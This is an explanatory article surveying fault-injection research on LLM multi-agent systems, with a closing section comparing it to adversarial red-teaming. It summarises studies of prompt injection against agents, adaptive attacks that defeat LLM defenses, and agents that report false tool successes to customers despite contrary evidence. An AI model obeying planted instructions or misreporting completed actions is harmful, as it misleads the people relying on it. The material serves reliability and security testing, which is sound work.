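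The flat topology gave the evidence a second route, which prevented many failures but few of the silent ones, which came without a warning. About 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs failed silently. Because the flat topology had far fewer other failures, silent ones made up 51.6% of its total, compared with 18.6% for the sequential topology.

Disturbing the network is a poor way to produce these faults, as it is with duplicated messages. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network in 3,600 runs, and in 36% of them the agents received nothing unusual. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. A fixed network delay caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in the other 41.7%.

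### Repairing a damaged exchange

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resends missing messages and removes duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and retrieves it again from the source if it isn't. This second kind resembles the reconciliation that agents can use after a lost confirmation.

| Fault | Success without protection | What raised it to 100% |
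|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Sending it again |
| Duplicated message | 0% | Removing the duplicate |
| Partial evidence | 55.6% | Checking the evidence and fetching it again |
| Evidence with a wrong identity | 50.0% | Checking the evidence and fetching it again |
| Old message | 100% | Nothing was needed |

The first kind of protection repaired 72 of the 106 failures and the second repaired the other 34, with no overlap. A developer who adds only retries would therefore leave the evidence faults unrepaired.

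On the harder forum tasks, checking and fetching the evidence again raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when the evidence was partial and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Both results matched the success rate in runs without a fault.

In these tests, the replacement evidence arrived intact. The researchers then let the same fault strike more widely, with 18 runs for each combination:

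| What the fault affects | Sequential: successes without and with protection | Flat: successes without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| The first handoff and the replacements | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Protecting a system against faulty messages requires at least one way to get the information that the fault doesn't affect. For example, if a bug in the stock agent's message format cuts off every message after 20 characters, asking the agent to repeat itself is useless because the repeated message will be cut off too. Reading the database directly could work, because that data doesn't pass through the faulty code.

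The 18 successes in the flat column hide some mistakes. In a related test, agents in the flat topology completed every task without protection, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted bad evidence. The second copy kept the final result correct. If the operators later removed the direct branch to save money, the verifier's mistakes would start to affect the final result.

Checks need not add much overhead when nothing is wrong. Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two web requests per fault-free run, or about 13% to 15% of all requests.

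### A study in which hierarchy did best

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They put one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. The systems wrote programs, solved mathematical puzzles, translated sentences and judged texts. Scores fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, in which each agent passes its work to the next.

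The word "hierarchical" has a different meaning here. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debate a question and a judge decides between them. The faulty agent was one of the debaters, so the judge also received an answer from a healthy one. Huang and colleagues attribute the good result to the fact that the agent at the top receives several versions of the answer. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the supervisor had one worker and received one version. In both studies, the best-performing structure gave the final decision-maker a second source.

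| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Hierarchical" | A top agent compares the work of several others | A supervisor relies on one worker |
| "Flat" | All agents discuss with one another | A chain with a second route for the evidence |
| Fault | One agent keeps making mistakes | One message goes missing, arrives late or changes on the way |
| Success | Score on the task | Completion of the task, in some cases with complete evidence |

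The type of fault matters as much as the name of the topology. If the worker itself makes the mistake, both copies of its evidence are wrong, so the direct branch in Zhou and colleagues' flat topology doesn't help. A second agent that does the same work independently helps whether the worker makes the mistake or its evidence is corrupted later, but this requires more computation than sending a second copy.

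The ranking by Huang and colleagues is also less certain than it looks. Both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, while one linear and one flat system only wrote programs. Errors hurt programming most, with an average drop of 22.6%, so the mix of tasks may have widened the gap between structures. The paper also reports the drop for the hierarchical structure inconsistently, giving both 12.1% and 9.2% in its conclusion. The main experiment never made the top agent faulty. In a smaller test on two of the six systems, one flat and one linear, mistakes by the agent that hands out the work did slightly more damage than mistakes by the agent that carries it out. A hierarchy might do much worse if its top agent were faulty.

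### Obvious mistakes can help

Huang and colleagues created faulty agents in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default replacing 20% of the lines in every message with wrong ones. This lets the tester control how many errors occur, which telling an agent to make mistakes doesn't guarantee.

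Syntax errors did less harm than errors that left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing. Raising the share of wrong lines in the affected messages from 40% to 60% improved the results in three of the six systems, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

Some injected errors improved the result. In one case, AutoInject added a mistake to a program next to an existing one that nobody had noticed. A second agent spotted the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both. A tester who looked only at the final scores might conclude that the system tolerates faults well, although the second agent had not flagged the original mistake.

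To make the systems more robust, the researchers told each agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that reads and corrects every message. In one linear system, the success rate at programming was 76.2% without faults and 43.3% with an AutoTransform agent. Both measures together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. These tests all used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

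### Fifteen faults in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faults, many of them in an agent's instructions or reasoning rather than in its messages to other agents.

| How the injector works | Faults |
|---|---|
| It changes a prompt before the run | Ambiguous role, blind trust, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
| It intercepts and rewrites an agent's output or history | Plan that can't work, missing key information, invented facts, wrong tool, wrong argument, badly formatted argument, lost memory, overlong context |
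| It redirects or repeats messages | Message sent back to its sender, flood of copies, message sent to the wrong agents |

The researchers applied these faults to three systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed series of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its agents check and revise each answer. In Camel, two agents cooperate to shop on a test website. Of the tasks a system solves without a fault, the robustness score is the share it still solves with the fault.

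| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous role | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% | 61% to 70% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% to 71% | 0% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17% to 41% | |
| Misdirected or repeated messages | Over 93% | Could not be injected | Could not be injected |

MetaGPT handled misdirected and repeated messages well because ordinary code removes duplicates and delivers only messages relevant to an agent's role, so the faulty messages never reach the language model. This result doesn't conflict with the poor results for partial evidence, because these faults don't alter the text of a message.

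MetaGPT also benefited from a shared message store. When key information went missing, agents could look it up there, and MetaGPT's score stayed above 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel. But when a plan contained an impossible step, its score fell to 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, because each step in MetaGPT depends on the one before. Table-Critic's agents checked the plans and repaired most of the bad ones, and its score stayed above 89%.

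Jia and colleagues conclude that systems that check and revise their work in a loop are more robust than linear ones. This is plausible, but the systems did different tasks. An answer to a question about a table may be easier to recover than a program, since the system can read the table again. Isolating the effect of structure would require all three systems to do the same tasks.

Vague instructions also raise a problem with the robustness score, which counts only finished tasks. If the injector replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately", no agent can work out the original request. A good agent would ask the user, but some of the systems had no way to do so.

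### When the stronger model did worse

In Table-Critic, one agent generates an answer, a judge checks the reasoning, and a third agent revises the answer if the judge finds a mistake. To test blind trust, the injector instructed the judge to accept the generator's work without checking it, then inserted errors into that work. The system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it could solve without faults when it used DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% when it used GPT-5.

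GPT-5 generally followed the bad instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. Huang and colleagues had also found that the stronger of two older models did worse when the fault was in its instructions. When they told an agent to introduce mistakes, scores fell by 18.2% with GPT-4o and 11.4% with GPT-3.5. When they inserted mistakes directly into messages, the drops were almost the same, at 11.3% with GPT-4o and 12.1% with GPT-3.5.

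This is weak evidence about how GPT-5 handles faulty messages, because the injector had switched off the check meant to catch them. To measure how well the judge detects errors, a tester would have to insert errors without changing the judge's prompt.

A judge that ignores a wrong instruction may also ignore a right one, so the result doesn't show that disobedience makes a system safer. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on faults that left the instructions intact. For example, when the injector inserted invented facts into MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%. A more reliable defense against blind trust would be to keep some checks in ordinary code, where a faulty prompt can't disable them.

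### Truncated and empty replies from the model

A faulty message between agents can begin with a faulty reply from the language model that one of them uses. AgentChaos, a tool that Gou Tan and colleagues presented in 2026, injects faults into these replies as they travel over the network, so testers don't need to change the agents' code. It can return a server error, wait until the request times out, send an empty reply, or cut the reply off at 30% of its length. It can also garble the characters or return the reply in the wrong format. Testers can apply each fault once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30% of calls.

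According to the project's page, truncation caused the largest losses. Agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again, but a truncated or empty reply looks valid, so the next agent continues with it. When the researchers used software to identify the cause of a failure from the record, it recognized truncation in only 4.3% of cases. Developers tended to blame the model instead. The paper *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers a benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, containing 275 runs of five agent systems, with ten kinds of fault and a fault-free control.

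The losses also differed between systems. The table shows how many percentage points each system lost on a set of programming problems, averaged over the faults.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder, a pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD, a debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen, a conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
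| EvoMAC, which revises its work repeatedly | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the table, the ranking of the four systems varies by model, although the project's page describes it as identical for all four models. MapCoder always comes last, but the other three change places. EvoMAC, for example, loses least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and is third with each of the other models. The figures support the narrower claim that MapCoder, a pipeline, was much more fragile than the other systems whichever model it used. This fits the poor results of linear systems elsewhere. When the fault affected every call, the differences between the systems largely disappeared. Similarly, a second route did not help Zhou and colleagues' agents once the fault affected all routes.

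### Following a fault from agent to agent

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal which message went wrong. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool, llmmas-otel, that injects faults and records their path. A developer uses it in three steps:

1. The developer marks points in an existing program, such as the start of a task, each agent's turn, and each message, tool call or model call.
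2. The developer runs a task without faults. The tool saves a record of each event, called a span, and links the spans into a trace of the whole run. The span for a message includes the sender, the receiver, an identifier and a fingerprint of the text.
3. The developer adds a rule such as "delay the planner's message to the coder by one second" and runs the task again. The affected span appears at the same place in the trace, with a label that names the fault.

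Comparing the two traces can show where the runs begin to differ. The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It can also make tools and models respond slowly, fail or return malformed output. Its list of faults doesn't include a plausible but wrong message, so testers would have to add that fault themselves.

The researchers tried the tool by adding a single delay of one second. They divided the resulting increase in running time by the length of the delay and called the result amplification. In a small demonstration with two agents, it was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software, gave very different numbers:

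| Delay in ChatDev | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Delaying the message seems worse by the mean and better by the median, so a few very slow runs probably raise the mean. Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the large numbers to a small delay spreading through many later steps. Random variation could also explain them, because ChatDev's agents can take a different number of steps each time. If two fault-free runs of the same task differ by 20 seconds, the same calculation gives an amplification of 20 without any fault. Comparing fault-free runs with one another would show how much of the amplification is due to random variation.

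### Letting the agents vote

Engineers can also give several agents the same job and use the answer that most of them give. If one program counts the votes, a fault in that program can spoil the result. In a voting scheme based on Byzantine fault tolerance, the agents instead send their answers directly to each other, pass on the answers they received, and then each take the majority. As with the computers that had to agree on whether to brake, the group needs at least four members to tolerate one that sends different answers to different agents.

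When four agents take part in the exchange, sharing one agent's answer takes 9 messages. The agent sends its answer to the other three, and each of them passes it on to the remaining two (3 + 6 = 9). If all four have an answer to share, they need 36 messages. Ordinary code can send and count these messages, so most of the resources go to having four agents do the work.

The scheme ensures that healthy agents reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. Suppose four stock agents each miscount 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, three or more will be wrong in only about 0.4% of cases, and exactly two in another 5%. If all four read the same database, they will agree on the wrong number whenever the database is outdated. Huang and colleagues point out that most multi-agent systems use the same language model for every agent, which makes shared mistakes more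 likely. Using different models and separate data sources would make the votes more independent.

Free text makes it harder to count votes. One agent may write "40 units left" and another "40 units left, 35 of them reserved". Both messages give the same count but could lead to different orders. Voting on a number in a fixed format or on the order itself is easier.

None of the experiments above tested Byzantine voting among agents, but a vote could help in the flat topology from Zhou and colleagues' study. After a fault at the evidence handoff, the decision agent may have two contradictory versions of the evidence and no majority. A third copy from the same worker would give the correct version a majority if only one delivery had gone wrong. If the worker had miscounted, all three copies would be wrong, and only an agent that had counted separately could reveal the mistake.

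## How far an injection result can be trusted

The success rate in an injection experiment depends on the faults the tester chose as well as on the system. The formula for coverage, the proportion of faults that the system handles correctly, makes this explicit. If there are several classes of fault,

coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all faults that belong to class i, and cᵢ is the share of faults in that class that the system handles correctly. The shares pᵢ add up to 1.

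In an invented example, the warehouse's purchasing agent meets only two kinds of fault. It handles 99% of lost messages, because a timer prompts it to ask again, but only 24% of partial messages, because it rarely notices that something is missing.

| Mix of faults | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% lost, 10% partial | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.24 | 91.5% |
| 50% lost, 50% partial | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.24 | 61.5% |

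Both rows describe the same agent. The mix of faults can even change which of two agents has the higher coverage. A second agent that handles 80% of both kinds of fault has 80% coverage whatever the mix, so the first agent does better only if lost messages make up more than about 75% of the faults. Testers should therefore publish the result for each class of fault, so that others can calculate coverage for the mix they expect in their own system.

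Coverage also leaves out how often faults occur. If one message in 1,000 is faulty, a coverage of 91.5% leaves 85 mishandled faults per million messages, and 61.5% leaves 385. An agent with poor coverage but a very reliable connection might mishandle fewer faults than either.

An injection experiment can measure the cᵢ, but the pᵢ have to come from another source, ideally records of the system in use. Iannillo and colleagues took their pᵢ from public bug reports, which overrepresent persistent faults.

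### What a perfect record shows

Suppose the agent handles partial messages correctly in all n runs of a test. Its true failure rate, q, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20.

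Small experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, protected sequential agents recovered from a damaged first handoff in all 18 runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. It would take about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the population of faults the tester sampled. For example, DriveFI's roughly 5,000 random injections into self-driving software caused no hazards, which gives a bound of about 0.06%. This doesn't conflict with the rate of at least 0.16% for Apollo, because about half of the random faults were bit flips in a different driving system.

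Repeated runs of one task are usually not independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and an agent that passes a task once always passes it. The repetitions then add no information, so the bound is about 26%, the same as for 10 runs. Real cases lie between this and full independence. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the bound is about 14%. If every run passes, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value or take one from other experiments.

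*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated runs for 89 combinations of a test case and a model, and classified each run by whether the agent saw evidence against the injected fault in time. In 78 of the combinations, every run had the same classification, so new tasks would probably have been more informative than further repetitions. Repetition is still the right way to measure how consistently an agent handles a particular task.

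### Four checks on an experiment

An experiment's design can also make its failure rate misleading. Testers can check that the fault reached its target, that the injector changed nothing else, that the runs with and without faults were otherwise alike, and that the oracle measured what matters.

A fault may never arrive because the run ends early or the agent doesn't use the affected tool. Zhou and colleagues compared each message as sent with what the receiver got, and set aside the 318 runs in which the fault was never applied. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, planted bugs in OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and recorded which code ran. The planted bug ran in 116 of 122 cases, and 65 of these led to a visible failure. In the other 51, OpenStack may have stopped the error from spreading, or the altered code may have been equivalent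 to the original. The experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations, so counting all 51 as evidence of fault tolerance would be wrong.

Whether a fault reaches a run can depend on the agent's behavior, so leaving out the runs that no fault reached changes what the result measures. In the MCP-Injector experiment, no fault reached 55 runs, and in 17 of these the agent called no tool but still gave a plausible answer. The average score fell by 60% with the 55 runs included and by 67% without them. The first figure describes agents working in a setting with these faults, and the second describes agents that meet a fault. A run in which the agent avoids its tools makes the first figure smaller but is left out of the second.

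A null injector shows whether the injection software disturbs the system, and it also provides a baseline for behavior that looks like a reaction to faults. Agents gave plausible answers without proper evidence from a tool in 27 of MCP-Injector's 450 runs with faults, in 21 runs with the null injector, and in 16 runs with no injector. Faults can therefore explain only a small part of this behavior, though it could easily be mistaken for a way of coping with broken tools.

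Iannillo and colleagues ran 18 statistical tests and found that this null injector made no significant difference. They corrected for the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but also makes a real side effect easier to miss. A confidence interval for the size of the effect would be better evidence that the injector is harmless.

The same researchers compared each faulted run with a null-injector run that used the same task and random seed. The seed fixes the injector's random choices but not everything the model does, so two matched runs can diverge before any fault occurs.

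Many studies also count a faulted run only if the agent first solved the task without a fault. This excludes tasks that are too hard for the agent, but it also selects lucky runs. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, and the injected fault has no effect. The agent will still fail 20% of the selected tasks in the faulted run, and the fault will appear to have caused that loss. The losses Zhou and colleagues calculated for their topologies have this weakness, although it hardly matters for losses of around 97%. A tester can correct for this bias by running the selected tasks once more without a fault and counting how many fail.

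A fair comparison of injectors also requires them to alter the same functions. De Rosa and colleagues used one injector that applies fixed rules and two that use language models. Across all their runs, 56% of the models' bugs and 49% of the rule-based bugs led to visible failures, but the injectors had altered different sets of functions. On the 37 functions that all three had altered, the rule-based bugs led to 19 visible failures and the two models' bugs led to 18 and 22.

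The oracle in the OpenStack experiment combined several checks. After asking OpenStack to attach a virtual disk, for example, the test program checked the reply and also wrote data to the disk and read it back. In Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines, 7 of the 23 rule-based bugs produced a reply that reported success although the result was unusable, so an oracle that checked only the replies would have counted them as successes.

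### Did the agent see the contrary evidence in time?

Checking the final state shows whether something went wrong, but not what information the agent had when it made its mistake. SSCBench examines this with simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the injector has blocked the change. One agent tells the traveler that the flight has changed and only then looks at the reservation. Another looks at the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the traveler that it has changed. Both agents make the same false statement, but only the second had evidence against it before making it.

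He and colleagues define the events as follows:

- A dependent use is a message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the affected fact. Simply looking the fact up does not count.
- Faulty reliance is a dependent use that treats the false claim as true. A run "adopts" the fault if this happens at least once.
- Counterevidence is information that contradicts the false claim. It must come from a source with at least as much authority, concern the same item and the same request or state, and be free of tampering by the injector. What the agent has seen must also be enough for it to recognize the contradiction.

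T_E is the time when all the counterevidence is in the text the model can see, and T_S is the time of the first dependent use after the fault. The evidence is in time if T_E < T_S, late if T_S < T_E, and absent if it never appears during the run.

The benchmark has four kinds of fault, called operators, with 30 cases each. The researchers accepted a case only after showing that some sequence of ordinary steps could reveal the contradiction before the first use. So if an agent never saw the evidence, it was because of the steps it took.

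Five models completed 1,191 runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189 of them. Three of the models ran each case three times and the other two ran it once. The main analysis uses only the first run of each case.

| Operator | False claim | Counterevidence | Runs with evidence in time / late / absent | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | The return flight has an earlier date | The date of the outbound flight, in the same reply | 149 / 0 / 0 | 149 of 149 |
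| PaySource | The payment belongs to a different category | The payment's identifier, in the same reply | 150 / 0 / 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | The customer ordered a different version of a product | The product record, once the agent has linked it to the order | 40 / 49 / 2 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | The tool has updated the reservation | The unchanged reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 / 27 / 57 | 101 of 141 |

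(The adoption figure for ItemOption leaves out control cases, so it covers fewer runs.)

In WriteEffect, the tool reports success but changes nothing. Agents relied on that report in 101 runs, and those runs fall into groups that support different claims.

| Runs | What happened | What the count supports |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | The agent relied on the false report | The fault spread into the agent's work |
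| 44 of the 101 | The agent saw counterevidence at some point | The truth came out during the run, before or after the mistake |
| 17 of the 44 | The agent saw it before relying on the report | The agent made the mistake despite the evidence |
| 27 of the 44 | The agent saw it only afterwards | The agent checked too late |
| 57 of the 101 | The agent never saw it | The agent did not obtain the evidence, although it could have |

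Agents relied on the report in 17 of the 57 runs in which the evidence arrived in time, a rate of 30%. Only these 17 runs can support the claim that agents ignore evidence. In the other 84 runs, the evidence was late or absent, and agents always relied on the report. The overall adoption rate of 72% is the average of 30% and 100%, weighted by how often agents looked at the reservation in time.

Even the 30% depends on which models were tested. The per-model counts imply that DeepSeek's Flash model accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna always saw the evidence in time and adopted the fault only once. The adoption rate alone doesn't distinguish DeepSeek V4 Pro from GPT-5.6 Terra, since both adopted the fault in every run, but V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, while Terra usually saw it too late.

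Runs with timely evidence may differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the evidence prevented mistakes. He and colleagues also removed a cue that led agents to reread the reservation. In 115 matched pairs of runs, the number with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115. The cue clearly made a difference, but it could also have influenced the agents in other ways.

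For ReturnDate, agents used the false date every time, even though the same reply contained dates that contradicted it.

An agent's final position can also hide an earlier mistake. The agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end of 26 of the 27 WriteEffect runs with late evidence, but still endorsed it at the end of 14 of the 17 with timely evidence. An oracle that examined only the final position would therefore pass nearly all the runs with late evidence, including any in which the agent had already misinformed a traveler. He and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether the agent avoided the mistake, whether it later changed its position, and whether it repaired the consequences.

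The rates come from four faults in two simulated settings, so they could be quite different elsewhere.

### Language models as judges

To decide when an agent first relied on a false claim, someone has to read the whole record of the run, and researchers often give this work to a language model. Iannillo and colleagues took the median of several scores, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

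He et al. compared a language-model judge with human reviewers. Three reviewers independently labeled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled any disagreement. The three agreed almost perfectly on whether a run had adopted the fault (κ = 0.97, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The judge was tested once with no information about the fault and once with a description of the false claim and what would contradict it.

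| | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for detecting adoption | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Found the exact step of the first faulty reliance | 34% | 49% |
| False alarms in faulted runs | 15 of 22 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms in runs without a fault | 3 of 39 | 5 of 32 |

The F1 score combines the share of adoptions that the judge found with the share of its reports that were correct. The judge scored 0.82. Agents had adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so a judge that answered "yes" for every faulted run would have scored 0.85.

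The judge usually passed runs that contained no fault. But when a run contained a fault that the agent handled correctly, the judge usually raised a false alarm, reporting that the agent had relied on the fault. It seems to have detected the fault rather than the agent's reaction. A benchmark with such a judge would underrate the agents that handle faults best. Researchers validating a judge should therefore include many faulted runs that the agent handled well.

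### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

The coverage formula assumes that the injected faults in each class behave like real ones. Roberto Natella, Domenico Cotroneo and Henrique Madeira studied this assumption for software bugs. They started from the idea that a bug in a released program must have escaped the developers' tests. An injected bug that most of those tests would catch is therefore a poor imitation of a real one.

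Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, injected more than 76,000 bugs, one at a time, into three mature programs. The types of bug came from earlier studies of real failures. He ran each altered program with 50 of the developers' tests, 3.8 million experiments in total, and called a bug unrepresentative if more than half of the tests detected it.

| Program | Share of code that the developers' full test suite runs | Unrepresentative bugs |
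|---|---|---|
| MySQL, a database system | 76% | 15% |
| PostgreSQL, a database system | 66% | 23% |
| RTEMS, an operating system for embedded computers | 96% | 72% |

The threshold of one half made little difference, because most bugs caused either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests to fail. RTEMS is small and thoroughly tested, so it has few places where a bug could plausibly have survived. Bugs injected into RTEMS at random would mostly be ones that the developers would have removed.

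Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) found a similar share, 15%, in a database system (*Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*). Natella and Cotroneo (2013) call it essential to filter out such bugs (*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*). These results come from one research group using one method, so they do not independently confirm each other.

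The criterion also measures only how hard a bug is to detect. A bug can escape every test and still be one that no programmer would write. *iBiR* (2020) uses reports of real bugs to decide what to inject. An injected fault is coupled with a real one, roughly, when tests that catch the injected fault also catch the real one. With 100 injected faults, *iBiR* produced faults coupled with the real one in 36% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary random changes to the code.

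At interfaces, testers usually inject the consequence of a bug rather than the bug itself. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) examined whether the errors testers usually inject resemble the consequences of bugs. They planted 2,957 bugs in three widely used software libraries and recorded which data reached the program using the library.

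Testers often corrupt a single bit or byte, but in one study, planted bugs that corrupted data at the interface affected more than 8 bytes in over half of the cases, and typically between 50 and 110. A wrong return value came with other corrupted data 75% of the time, whereas existing tools changed only the return value. The "actual" errors in the study's title also came from planted bugs, because too few real bugs could be found in such mature libraries.

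The same problem could arise with agents. A bug in the stock agent might corrupt the count, the time and the note about reserved goods together, while a test that changes only the count leaves the rest of the message intact. The purchasing agent might then notice a contradiction that the real bug would not have caused. The details of injected agent faults are often guesses too. Iannillo and colleagues, for example, chose MCP-Injector's 30-second delay and its share of altered words by hand.

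However, a fault need not be realistic to be useful. Lanzaro and colleagues accept that realism matters less in ordinary testing, where invalid values help expose inputs that make the software fail. De Rosa and colleagues similarly distinguish bugs useful for checking a test suite from bugs that represent those in released software.

For example, a tester might tell the purchasing agent that there are 9,000 units on a shelf that holds 500. The stock agent may never send that number. But if the purchasing agent accepts it, the range check is missing or broken, and the agent would presumably accept 600 as well. One run is enough to show this, and the developer can repair the check without knowing how often such a number would arrive. The frequency matters for deciding which repairs to make first, or for estimating a failure rate from the test results.

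## How fault injection differs from adversarial red-teaming

A wrong stock count can also be deliberate. Suppose the shelf holds 340 units, but the purchasing agent receives the message "40 units left at 09:00" and orders goods that the warehouse doesn't need. A bug may have cut off the first digit, or a dishonest supplier may have changed the message to sell more. The agent sees the same message in both cases, and a tester could send it in a fault injection experiment or a red-teaming exercise. The two methods differ in how testers choose such messages and in what they can conclude from the outcome.

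| | Fault injection | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | A tester, from a list of faults that could occur by accident | A person or program trying to make the system misbehave |
| Does the choice adapt to the system's responses? | Usually not | Yes, in a thorough exercise |
| What counts as failure? | Wrong, late or missing service | The opponent reaches a forbidden goal, such as obtaining private data |
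| What does the result estimate? | How often the system mishandles faults like those on the list | The least that a determined opponent could achieve |
| Which repairs follow? | Timeouts, retries, plausibility checks, second sources | Secret keys, narrower permissions, human approval of risky actions |

An attacker's adaptation can change the results drastically. Suppose the developer makes the purchasing agent compare each count with the day's sales. An injector keeps altering counts in the same way, so a lower failure rate is a real improvement for those faults. A supplier who notices that the old change no longer works will try a count that fits the sales figures, or alter the sales figures too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 defenses for language models, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded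 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Such a test measures the share of attacks on a given list that the system withstands. Statistically, this is closer to fault injection than to red-teaming, even though every input is hostile.

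The repairs differ because an opponent, unlike an accidental fault, can work around a defense. The checksum on a car's wheel-speed message catches most random damage, but someone who knows the formula can forge a message that passes. Some repairs for accidental faults even help an opponent. For example, retrying recovers a lost message but also gives someone who can tamper with messages another attempt.

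### The average case and the worst case

Let L(x) be the probability that the system fails when it meets a disturbance x, which can be a fault or an attack. Fault injection with a realistic fault model estimates

average failure rate = Σ P(x) L(x),

where P(x) is the share of all faults that are of kind x. (This is one minus the coverage from the previous section.) Red-teaming looks for

worst case = max L(x), over all x in A,

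where A is the set of inputs that the opponent can produce. P(x) does not appear in the second formula, because an opponent who has found an input that works can use it every time.

For example, suppose a message can go wrong in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the purchasing agent always fails on one of them and handles the rest correctly. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%. A tester who injects a randomly chosen fault 300 times has only about a 26% chance of injecting the one that causes the failure.

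Finding no failures is also weaker evidence of robustness in red-teaming than in fault injection. Independent random injections that cause no failures put an upper bound on the failure rate, but unsuccessful attacks don't, because they aren't a random sample and a more skilful opponent might succeed on the next attempt. A successful attack, however, proves the worst case is at least that bad.

To test the effects of hardware faults, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two random bits in one of a language model's weights, choosing a new weight for each run. One of their benchmarks measures how often an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. On average, the bit flips changed this attack success rate by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points in three models.

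The researchers then picked one fault that had caused an attack to succeed and repeated all the tasks with it. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in one group of tasks. The damaged model still completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before, so a test of normal performance would not have revealed the problem. Because Rubey and colleagues chose this fault for its effect, the result does not show how typical bit flips affect attack success. To exploit this fault, an attacker would also need a way to flip those two bits.

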